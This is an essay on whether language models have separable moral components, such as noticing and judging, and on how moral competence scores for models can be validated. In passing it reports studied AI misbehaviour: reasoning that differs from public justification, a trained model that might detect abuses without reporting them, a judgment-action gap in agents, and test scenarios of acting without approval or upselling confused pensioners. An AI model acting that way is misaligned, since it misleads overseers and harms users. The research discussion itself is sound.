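Suppose an ablation experiment shows that a model uses one set of attention heads to pick out morally relevant facts and another to reach verdicts. A critic could still deny that the model has moral sensitivity, because nothing in it resembles the unease that makes a person reread a sentence about confiscated passports. More such experiments would not settle this disagreement, which is about what a component is. Some philosophers define mental capacities by what they do, while others define them by whatever makes their properties occur together, which for human capacities may be something that language models lack.

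### Defining a component by its job

On the functional view, a component is a role, meaning a pattern of inputs, outputs and relations to other states. Moral sensitivity takes in a situation and returns its morally relevant features, and judgment turns those features into a verdict:

features = N(situation)

verdict = J(features)

Any system that computes N has moral sensitivity, whatever the system is made of.

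In *The rise of moral cognition*, Greene (2014) takes a similar view of morality as a whole and compares it to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. Greene argues that moral thoughts and feelings belong together because they promote cooperation. Guilt, for example, motivates people to cooperate, and gratitude rewards others for cooperating. Moral thoughts and feelings seem to rely on general-purpose mental mechanisms, such as those for learning from experience or resisting impulses. Greene predicts that nobody will find specifically moral mechanisms, but admits that ruling them out would take an exhaustive search.

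If moral sensitivity is defined only as taking in a situation and returning features, a program that flags every document containing "passport" or "bribe" meets the definition, though nobody would credit it with moral sensitivity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, answer a similar worry about arithmetic. A system that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table, but a system with a general method would be competent even if no person adds that way.

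The same standard can apply to noticing. A story with 20 yes-or-no details has more than a million versions, so a system that had only memorised examples would fail on most of them. A functional definition of noticing should therefore cover unfamiliar cases and harmless lookalikes, such as photocopied passports.

This reply works, but it doesn't specify how much of the human role to include. A person who notices the passports will usually also feel uncomfortable, remember them a week later and hesitate to sign the contract. Suppose a model lists the passports in its summary and then drafts the contract without comment. It has moral sensitivity if the role is only to notice and report the passports, but not if the role includes hesitating. Researchers can't determine by experiment where the role ends, so those who report that a model has moral sensitivity should say which of these effects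 they tested.

### Defining a component by its cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd described natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together, typically because of an underlying mechanism. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because of common descent, although some individuals lack some of them. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson applies the idea to medicine. The process behind a disease explains why its symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course go together.

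Kinds are useful because they support predictions. A doctor who diagnoses bacterial pneumonia can expect antibiotics to help. Viral pneumonia can cause the same cough and fever, but antibiotics won't cure it. Noticing a moral problem supports predictions too, since we expect a colleague who noticed the passports to be bothered by them and to bring them up again.

In people, several causes plausibly keep these effects together. Emotion draws attention to suffering, adults correct children who ignore it, and people who never notice how they treat others lose friends. The brain systems for emotion, attention and memory are also closely connected. Language models have no childhood or friends, and if they have anything like emotions, they acquired them differently. On this view, a model that passes every test of noticing may resemble the patient with viral pneumonia, in that it shows the same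 signs but the usual predictions may fail.

Millière and Rathkopf object to definitions of this kind. If the physical implementation of a competence is part of its definition, a system that runs on silicon can't have any human competence, and no experiment could show otherwise. They recommend comparing algorithms instead of physical materials.

Defenders of natural kinds can reply that the human causes are a hypothesis and not part of the definition. Researchers could discover that emotion does little to make the properties of noticing occur together in humans, and that post-training makes the same properties occur together in models, so that a model that mentions the passports also reliably hesitates over the contract. The reply is good only if its defenders would then accept that the model has a counterpart of moral sensitivity, because refusing would rule models out by definition.

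### Whether human moral judgment is a kind

It is also disputed whether human morality forms natural kinds at all. The philosopher Victor Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, argues that moral judgment is one. When people call an act morally wrong, and not just bad manners, they typically think of it in four ways:

- It is serious.
- It is wrong in other places and times too.
- It is wrong whatever the authorities say.
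- It is wrong as a matter of fact, so that someone who disagrees is mistaken.

Kumar claims that these features support one another. In a 1985 study by Judith Smetana, young children were told that an act with a made-up name, such as "piggling", was wrong at home and at school. They tended to infer that it was also serious and that permission would not make it acceptable. This is good evidence that children expect the features to go together. Kumar also cites Blair's psychopathic offenders, who gave unusual answers on several features at once, but their wish to look reformed could explain those answers.

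Kumar follows the philosopher Shaun Nichols in suggesting that emotion during childhood binds the features together. A patient who developed psychopathic traits after brain damage in adulthood could still tell moral from conventional wrongs, as we would expect if emotion had already bound the features. One patient is weak evidence, but if emotion builds the cluster and is not needed to maintain it, a system without emotions could perhaps acquire the cluster from people who have it.

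Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley deny that moral judgments form a unified category. Their test, as quoted by Sackris and Larsen (2023) in *Are There "Moral" Judgments?*, is whether moral judgments "share some feature that enables important universal generalizations" about what is distinctive of them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley considered several candidate features and rejected them all.

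*The Disunity of Morality* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2017) compares morality to memory. Scientists once treated memory as one thing, but a brain lesion left the patient H.M. with severe problems remembering events, while his memory for facts and skills remained largely intact. Research progressed faster once scientists studied the kinds of memory separately.

Some brain imaging supports the comparison. In *Is Morality Unified?*, Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011) found that judging dishonesty, sexual disgust and physical harm involved different brain networks, which researchers associate with thinking about other minds, with emotion and with understanding actions. In *Where in the brain is morality?*, Young and Dungan (2012) reviewed the literature and concluded that morality relies on general processes in many parts of the brain. These findings count against a moral organ, but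 they don't refute Kumar, because several brain processes could produce judgments with the same four features.

The counterexamples are a more direct challenge. In one, from Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley, a teacher tells a child to lie as part of a lesson about trust. Many people would then find the lie acceptable, so a moral matter seems to depend on authority. Kumar replies that the teacher's authority only determines what the child should do, and that the duty to obey the teacher does not itself depend on anyone's authority.

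I think this reply proves too much, because it would erase the distinction between morality and convention. By the same reasoning, guests have a duty to respect their host's rules, and that duty doesn't depend on the host's say-so either. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would then be a moral matter.

Conversely, Sackris and Larsen offer cases of judgments that they say have all four features but aren't moral, such as Galileo's judgment that the Earth goes round the Sun. This objection doesn't apply to Kumar's account, because Kumar is describing what the word "moral" adds to judgments about how people should treat one another.

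Kumar is probably right that the four features tend to go together in people's minds. But his theory allows typical, atypical and borderline moral judgments, so the cluster is a weak standard for a model to meet. The dispute is also about moral judgment as a whole. Memory for events may be a single kind even if memory as a whole is not, and moral sensitivity could likewise be a kind even if morality is not.

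### Mental categories and brain organisation

Neuroscientists have a broader version of this argument, about which set of mental categories, or cognitive ontology, to use. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised the common practice of inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, because most regions take part in many tasks. Suppose a region is active in 60% of studies of moral judgment and 30% of other studies. If half of all studies concern moral judgment, activity in that region raises the probability that a study concerns moral judgment from 50% to 67%. If only one study in ten does, the probability rises from 10% to 18%.

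Poldrack and others suspect that the categories cause some of the trouble. Words such as "attention" and "memory" come from everyday language and older psychology, and may not match how the brain is organised. Poldrack helped start the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue that links mental processes to the tasks researchers use to measure them. Some researchers would redraw mental categories to match brain organisation. Others reply that a category can be useful without having its own part of the brain, just as "vehicle" is a useful category even though vehicles don't all share a mechanism.

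If ablation shows that noticing a moral issue and judging it share attention heads in a model, this is a difference from people only if the human brain keeps the two apart. The lesion studies hardly tested moral sensitivity, so they give little evidence that it does. Requiring separate parts in a model could therefore hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

### One set of parts and two scores

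A hypothetical model reads supplier audits. Its noticing score is the share of hidden abuses it mentions without a hint, and its judging score is the share of its verdicts that are sound when someone has pointed out the abuse. In this example, false alarms stay constant.

| Condition | Noticing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 90% |
| Instruction to look for labour abuses | 85% | 90% |
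| Neurons most important for noticing removed | 30% | 61% |
| Neurons most important for judging removed | 32% | 60% |
| Random neurons removed | 59% | 89% |

The instruction improves noticing without changing judging, so the two scores can change separately. But removing either set of neurons harms both abilities by about the same amount, which suggests that the abilities depend on largely the same parts of the model.

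On the functional view, the model has a counterpart of each component. It fills the judging role well and the noticing role less well. The shared neurons don't matter, just as cooking and serving remain two jobs in a café where one person does both. A stricter functionalist would also want to know whether the model's verdicts depend on the features it notices, which the table doesn't show.

Someone who ties the components to human causes would conclude that the model has neither, whether or not the neurons overlapped. A more flexible defender of natural kinds would look for causes inside the model. Since one set of parts apparently supports both abilities, they would probably describe a single kind, perhaps a general ability to evaluate conduct, that the two tasks measure in different ways. A researcher who wants mental categories to match mechanisms would also merge the two labels, at least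 for this model.

I think the functional answer is enough for a company deciding whether to let the model screen audits. The company needs to know that the model will miss 40% of abuses without the instruction and 15% with it. A developer who wants to improve noticing through further training also needs to know about the parts. Training that changes neurons shared by noticing and judging could also change the model's verdicts, so the developer should retest judging afterwards.

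### What learning from human writing changes

Language models are an awkward case for both views because they learned from text shaped by human moral psychology. When a structure appears independently in two places, as camera-like eyes did in octopuses and vertebrates, this suggests that it is useful. Similar moral categories in people and models are weaker evidence of a common organisation, because the model could have copied the pattern from human text. In the same way, someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, and so know part of the structure of colour vision without being able to see.

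A model could even copy a dissociation. If its training data described the vmPFC patients, it could probably answer dilemmas as they did with all its parts intact. Removing parts gives better evidence than comparing answers, because a model doesn't learn from descriptions of patients how to fail when researchers remove some of its attention heads.

Copying the pattern may still require some of the process that produces it. To predict what a character in a novel will do next, a model may have to work out what the character has noticed and what they want. The extent to which models do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between components.

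Text may teach models to judge moral problems better than it teaches them to notice them. People usually write about a moral problem only after noticing it, and they include the facts that matter. This could help explain why, on the new stories by Kilov and colleagues, some models did worse than lay people at finding moral features but not at reaching conclusions. This explanation is a guess, and training on long records of ordinary work might close the gap.

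Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, argued that people would have to learn more about how brains form structured thoughts before they could build morality into a flexible machine. Developers have since built models that analyse dilemmas well without that knowledge. Whether this refutes Greene depends on whether the models acquired morality or only learned the patterns of moral language in text.

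Millière and Rathkopf consider an argument that human cognition is the only proper standard for models, because models learned from human data and people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for categories that guide a search without setting conditions that every system must meet. This is sensible advice about what to look for, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying, because a researcher who starts with human categories is especially likely to find traces of them in a system trained on human writing.

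### Human-centred bias

Researchers can also be too reluctant to credit models with abilities. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this bias. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a model's method as not genuine because people use a different one. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused the failure.

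Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, or by checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar. Researchers could test moral sensitivity in a similar way. Instead of asking the model to list moral features, they could change the confiscated passports to photocopies and check whether its recommendation about the supplier changes.

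Comparisons with people can be unfair too. In one study of complex sentences, people had received training and feedback while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the related habit of judging other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. An example would be assuming that a tired auditor would notice the passports on page 41.

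These warnings apply less easily to noticing than to most abilities. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Counting letters is separate from reasoning by analogy, so a model that fails an analogy puzzle because it can't count may still be good at analogies. But picking out a morally important fact among unimportant ones is a large part of moral sensitivity. If a model misses the passports because the audit is full of delivery times, we can't simply treat those details as an auxiliary demand and credit the model with the ability.

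### Components native to models

Another option is to identify the components that models have instead of looking for human ones. Millière and Rathkopf expect that studying tasks and mechanisms together could eventually produce new categories that explain models' strengths and weaknesses better than human categories do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly call for concepts based on how AI systems are organised and what they can demonstrably do.

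One candidate for a moral component in language models is the general evaluation of good and bad, which the shared heads in small models seem to support. Another is the refusal of harmful requests, which can survive training that makes a model volunteer harmful responses. Theories of human morality don't usually treat refusal as a separate component, but it is a large part of a chatbot's ordinary conduct.

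Researchers could search for more components by removing small parts of a model, one set at a time, and recording how each removal changes a wide range of behaviours. Behaviours that repeatedly change together may depend on a single component. Suppose the effects of 200 removals on refusing bomb-making requests correlate at 0.9 with their effects on refusing to write insults, but at 0.1 with their effects on honesty. The two kinds of refusal would then probably depend on the same component, and honesty on a different one.

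Human assumptions would still affect the result through the choice of behaviours. If nobody included a test of unprompted noticing, no component for noticing could appear. Researchers would also need to repeat the search on models from different developers. A component that kept appearing under different training methods would be more likely to be a natural kind, and researchers could then ask what causes it.

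## Validating a moral competence score without human correlates

Suppose a test finds that a model notices 60% of the abuses hidden in supplier audits. A company that relies on this score needs reason to believe that the score will hold for other audits and that it reflects noticing rather than, say, a habit of writing long summaries. Psychologists answer such questions about tests of people partly by comparing scores with facts about the test-takers' lives.

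### What human scores are compared with

Scores on Rest's Defining Issues Test rise with age and education, as a theory of moral development predicts. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test as also building on Kohlberg's age-related stages. Psychologists can also check a test against clinical groups, since a test of moral feeling would be suspect if patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did well on it. They can also check whether people with high scores behave better.

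Language models have only weak analogues of the human correlates used to validate moral competence scores. A model's release date or amount of training mostly tracks its general capability. Post-training is a little like education, but if developers train a model to give the kind of answer a test rewards, a higher score afterwards is little evidence of moral competence. No models have an independently diagnosed moral deficit.

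Models behave well or badly, so their conduct is the closest analogue to a human correlate, but conduct is a weak check even for people. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that real moral decisions often differ greatly from answers to hypothetical cases, especially when those cases give little context. Several studies also suggest that professional ethicists behave no better than other people. A weak link with conduct need not invalidate human tests, because they have other support that tests of models mostly lack.

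### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Freire and colleagues trace the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who separated speakers' underlying knowledge of a language from their use of it. The worry is that a model's moral performance may exceed its moral competence.

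The first difficulty Haas and colleagues describe, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training text without reasoning about the case. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised the existing test questions and the commentary on them. The team therefore wants adversarial questions that models have not seen, designed to expose imitation. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which would make the son both the child's father and its half-brother. This resembles incest but raises different moral issues, so a model that objected to it as incest would be responding to the resemblance.

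The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations interact and some matter only in context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing relevant and irrelevant details in the same question. If a model changed its answer only for the relevant ones, that would be positive evidence of competence, not just evidence that it survived an attempt to trick it. They also recommend varying the wording and format, because models can give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

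The third difficulty the roadmap identifies is moral pluralism, meaning that norms vary across cultures and domains. Clever question design can't solve this, and the roadmap suggests an international effort to develop culturally specific tests. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but the roadmap is a plan for testing whether they are and does not itself show that they aren't.

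The definition also requires more than most of the proposed tests can show, because saying that a model answered *on the basis of* a consideration is a causal claim. Changing the details of a question can support that claim, but the model could still be responding to some other feature that changes with them.

### Cross-examining a model

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) turned the idea of adversarial testing into a procedure. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and had another model classify each answer by type of argument, such as an argument from consequences. Each type has standard critical questions, which the tested model then had to answer. Two judge models scored whether the tested model's claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

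The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a 0 to 1 scale. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, which says that imitation collapses under questioning, does not hold for these dilemmas. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, but only 18.2% of defences failed, and judges failing defences at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time.

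A skilled debater can also defend a randomly chosen position. Researchers could control for this by assigning models random verdicts and scoring the defences in the same way. If assigned verdicts scored as well as the models' own, the procedure would be measuring skill in argument. Every model with readable reasoning used a different type of argument in its reasoning than in its public justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This already gives some reason for doubt, although classification errors probably account for some of these differences.

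### Stability under rewording

Researchers can measure stability by asking the same moral question in several ways and calculating how often the answer changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A score that changes with these labels is weak evidence about a model's moral judgment.

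Some rewordings also test whether a model applies what it knows. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept each dilemma and the person's demographic identity the same, but either stated the identity or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model had to infer the identity, even when it inferred correctly. Models seem to recognise a fact without treating it as morally important, though they may simply have learned to be careful around explicit labels.

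Stable answers are necessary but not enough, so the test also needs to change details that should alter the answer, for example by replacing the workers' confiscated passports with photocopies.

### Agreement between methods

A more demanding check is to measure each component in at least two ways. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod table for this purpose in 1959. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out their criteria for use in ergonomics. Under these criteria, two measures of the same trait must correlate well, and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even different traits measured by the same method.

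The correlations below are invented. They describe a population of models whose noticing and judging were each measured with a written test and a simulated workplace task. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Noticing, written | Judging, written | Noticing, workplace | Judging, workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, written | (0.90) | | | |
| Judging, written | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
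| Noticing, workplace | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Judging, workplace | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (0.85) |
| General capability | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The two noticing scores correlate at 0.45 and the two judging scores at 0.50. Both correlations exceed the 0.35 between different components measured by different methods, which is encouraging. But different components measured by the same method correlate at 0.70 and 0.65, so the scores depend more on the method than on the component.

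Controlling for capability with a partial correlation lowers the correlation between measures of the same component to about 0.22. The correlation between different components falls to about 0.03 when they are measured by different methods, but remains at about 0.51 when they are measured by the same method. There is some component-specific signal, but a study of 53 models could easily miss it because the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 would run from −0.06 to 0.47. Detecting the correlation with 80% probability would require about 160 independent models.

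In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the team grouped formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

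Desai and colleagues present refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as an exception, because they needed separate traits to predict models' answers well on the two kinds of test. But the scores were strongly negatively correlated, and the team's single-trait model could not represent a negative relationship, so one trait, strictness, might explain both. Even a successful table would show only that two scores measure different things, and the names given to the scores would still need other evidence.

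### Conduct in new tasks

A moral score should also help predict what a model does in situations its developers did not train it for. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a suitable design. For each scenario, researchers ask the model, as an observer, what would be right, then make it the agent in a matched scenario and log its action. The difference between its judgment and its action is the judgment-action gap, which psychologists have studied in people since Augusto Blasi's 1980 review.

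Matching the scenarios matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the gap as widening sharply in autonomous agents, but part of the reason could be that agent tasks also include goals, tools and social pressure. Jung and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire scores with advice had a similar weakness, because the questions and tasks differed in many ways.

A model can also behave well without being morally competent. *Principled Under Pressure* describes refusal as a mechanism, added in post-training, that uses only a small part of what a model represents about morality. A test that measured only this mechanism could predict refusals very well. The new tasks should therefore include cases where the right action is to speak up or help. The score should also predict conduct better than general capability does.

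### Models altered on purpose

Researchers can create models with a particular deficit, since they can't recruit models already diagnosed with one. *MindShift* (2025) did something like this for personality by prompting models towards particular traits and giving them the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction in 95 to 100% of cases. This mostly shows that the models understood the questions, because a model that follows an instruction to act anxious will also give anxious answers. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the questionnaire is a valid test of models' personality.

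Training gives a better comparison than instructing the model because the model receives no instruction during the test. Models with emergent misalignment could be used, but their narrow training changes so much that a lower moral score would not identify the component responsible. A more precise experiment would train one copy of a model to leave labour abuses out of its summaries, and another to excuse abuses that a user points out. If the scores are valid, the noticing score should fall only in the first copy and the judging score only in the second.

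If the scores behaved this way, they could detect two faults, but they might still be too crude to detect the smaller differences between ordinary models. The copy that omits abuses might also detect them and not report them.

### Agreement with changes inside the model

Interventions inside the model could help distinguish failing to notice a moral problem from noticing it but not mentioning it. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) cites a strict account of validity, which requires that the attribute exist in the system and that differences in it cause differences in the score. Ablation and steering can test the causal requirement directly. For example, researchers might identify the components a model needs to notice abuses in audits. If the noticing score is valid, weakening those components should also lower the model's score on stories and make it miss more abuses as an agent,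 with little effect on its moral judgments.

Agreement across such different tasks would be strong evidence that the scores have a common cause, but it would not show that the cause is moral, as Liga and colleagues' heads for good and bad illustrate. Disagreement would be weaker evidence against a common cause, because redundant parts could hide one.

### Can models rank moral violations?

Some researchers test whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, which requires neither human correlates nor an answer key. Suppose a model judges that wounding civilians is worse than destroying a temple, that destroying the temple is worse than hitting an ally's tank, and that hitting the tank is worse than wounding civilians. These judgments form a cycle, so they are not transitive, and no scale of wrongness could produce all three.

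*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on violations of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, with care divided into physical and emotional care. Each model chose the worse violation in all 21 pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. The team read the probability of each answer directly from the model's next-word predictions, so it did not need repeated runs.

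| Standard | What the probabilities must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, with at least 50% for the worse act in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking, with at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | A mixture of several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

The random utility standard allows a model's choices to reflect a mixture of moral views, each with its own ranking of the options. Haas and colleagues think that widely used models should accommodate more than one set of commitments, and this standard makes the idea testable, because even a mixture limits which choice probabilities are possible. If 95% of the rankings put A above B and 95% put B above C, at least 90% must put A above C, so a model that chose A over C with a probability of 70% would fail.

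Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable, but 36 passes out of 60 is far more than random choices would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random answers would pass the weakest standard about once in 416 attempts. GPT-5.2 passed it in 10 of its 12 sets.

A preference for one answer position can also create a ranking. If the pairs always follow one fixed order of principles, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce that order perfectly, and reversing the presentation would reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened with Grok at one severity level, where physical harm fell from first place to sixth. Across all models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count is strict, because a swap between two neighbouring principles counts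 as a change, but the result is still a serious problem for anyone who reads the rankings as moral values.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility standards. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. The team calls this an artifact because the averaged ranking often matched none of the individual ones. That may be too harsh, since averaging over both orders is a normal way to remove position bias. The agreement between models is still weak evidence of shared values, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level.

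The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Models that deliberate might give more coherent rankings, and developers now release many such models.

### Four structural conditions

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested coherence in action by putting nine models in three simulated jobs. An environmental agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's approval, a support agent whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and a financial agent whether to explain a data policy or just link to it. The researchers treated both options as defensible in the basic version of each case.

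The researchers then varied the wording and the stakes, with five versions of each, and ran every combination 100 times. In further runs, they added information that made one option better for everyone and clearly permitted. Each model completed 10,500 trials. In the table, p is how often the model takes the action and c is how often it chooses the option that everyone prefers.

| Condition | What it requires | How the team scores it |
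|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability (S) | The same verdict under different wordings | 1 minus the normalised spread between wordings |
| Monotonicity (M) | No reversals as the stakes rise | Net change in p divided by total movement |
| Decisiveness (D) | No coin-toss decisions | 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the stakes |
| Pareto viability (P) | Choosing the option that everyone prefers | 2c − 1 |

Libert and colleagues correct S and M for sampling noise. Without that correction, action rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 40% and 60% would give an M of 50/70, or 0.71. The overall score is

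C = (S × M × D × max(0, P))^(1/4)

so a zero on any condition makes the total zero.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording alone changed one model's action rate by 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes, and eight of the nine models had a worst-case change above 50 points. With 100 runs per version, chance can't explain changes that large.

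The average scores are a poor basis for ranking models. Across the nine models, scores on the chemical leak correlate at −0.58 with scores on the financial case and at 0.38 with scores on the upgrade, while scores on the financial case and the upgrade correlate at −0.34. These figures are rough with so few models, but they show no sign of a general trait that all three jobs measure. Libert and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate a method, not to rank models.

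The cross-examination study tested the same nine models, and Henselmans and colleagues say competence "dissociates" because the models could defend verdicts they could not keep stable. GPT-5.4 had the best defence score and the worst structural score. But the studies used different dilemmas and formats, and answering questions about an argument may be easier than acting consistently.

### Consistently bad systems

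A model could pass all these tests of coherence and still have terrible values. Reversing every answer in a transitive ranking produces another transitive ranking, so a model that considered wounding civilians the least serious violation could score perfectly. The structural score has a similar limitation. If a model always did the opposite of what it does now, S, M and D would stay the same and only P would change sign.

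P rules out some bad systems, such as one that harms everyone against everyone's wishes. But it still allows a score of 1 for a support agent that always sells confused pensioners the upgrade, even when it costs half their monthly pension, unless everyone involved agrees that the agent should not do this.

Even P has less influence on the score than it may seem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the financial case despite a P of only 0.43, because it was nearly perfect on the other three conditions. If it disclosed information whenever everyone wanted it disclosed, a P of 0.43 means it withheld information in only 43% of the cases where everyone wanted it withheld.

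Libert and colleagues reply that they are measuring a minimum standard that any acceptable system must meet, whatever its values. This is a good answer if developers use the score to reject unreliable systems, but it doesn't justify calling the score moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense, because none of S, M or D requires the system to respond to morally relevant considerations. A test of competence needs at least some cases with an answer key, preferably ones on which different moral traditions agree.

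### The dual-validity framework

Lin's framework, first posted in 2025, combines two traditions that psychologists usually keep apart. The psychometric tradition deals with what a score means, using evidence from the content of the test, the process behind the answers, the structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. The causal tradition deals with what an experiment shows. Researchers need both when a model's output is also the measurement, because an unreliable measure can make an experiment worthless, and confounding in the experiment can make a bad measure look valid.

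In the experiment with the two altered copies, training a model to omit abuses might also shorten its summaries, which would threaten internal validity. The result might not hold for other models (external validity), or the training might change what the model reports but not what it detects (construct validity). Treating repeated runs of one copy as separate test-takers would undermine the statistical conclusion.

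Lin also argues that the evidence required depends on the claim. Describing a model's behaviour requires the least, claiming that it simulates people requires more, and claiming that its internal processes help explain human thought requires the most. Lin recommends "computational analogs", concepts that keep a human construct's theoretical role without assuming the same mechanism. This suits a functional view of moral components. The framework is more useful for identifying missing evidence than for deciding how much is enough.

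### When to report separate scores

Testing companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to report marks for each part of an exam. A separate score is worth reporting only if it predicts a test-taker's true level on that part better than the total does. For two components with equally reliable tests and unrelated errors, this requires

reliability > ((1 + r)² − 2) / 2r

where r is the correlation between the true levels of the two components.

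| True correlation of noticing and judging | Reliability each test must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 |

Highly correlated components need very reliable tests to justify separate scores. Hardly any test could be reliable enough for components as closely correlated as noticing and reasoning were in *MoReBench*. Reliability should also be measured across changes in wording and format, since almost any test can look reliable when an identical prompt is repeated.

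Meeting this threshold is not enough, because two very reliable scores could differ only in how they were marked. Measures of the same component should still agree across methods after researchers control for capability, and they should agree more than measures of different components do. There should also be a double dissociation between noticing and judging. Finally, the noticing score should predict which abuses a model misses in new agent tasks better than the total score does.

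None of the moral tests discussed here has met all of these requirements. Developers can still report, for example, that a model mentioned 60% of the hidden abuses in a set of long audits and gave sound verdicts on 90% once someone pointed them out. Until better evidence exists, they should name each score after the task it describes.
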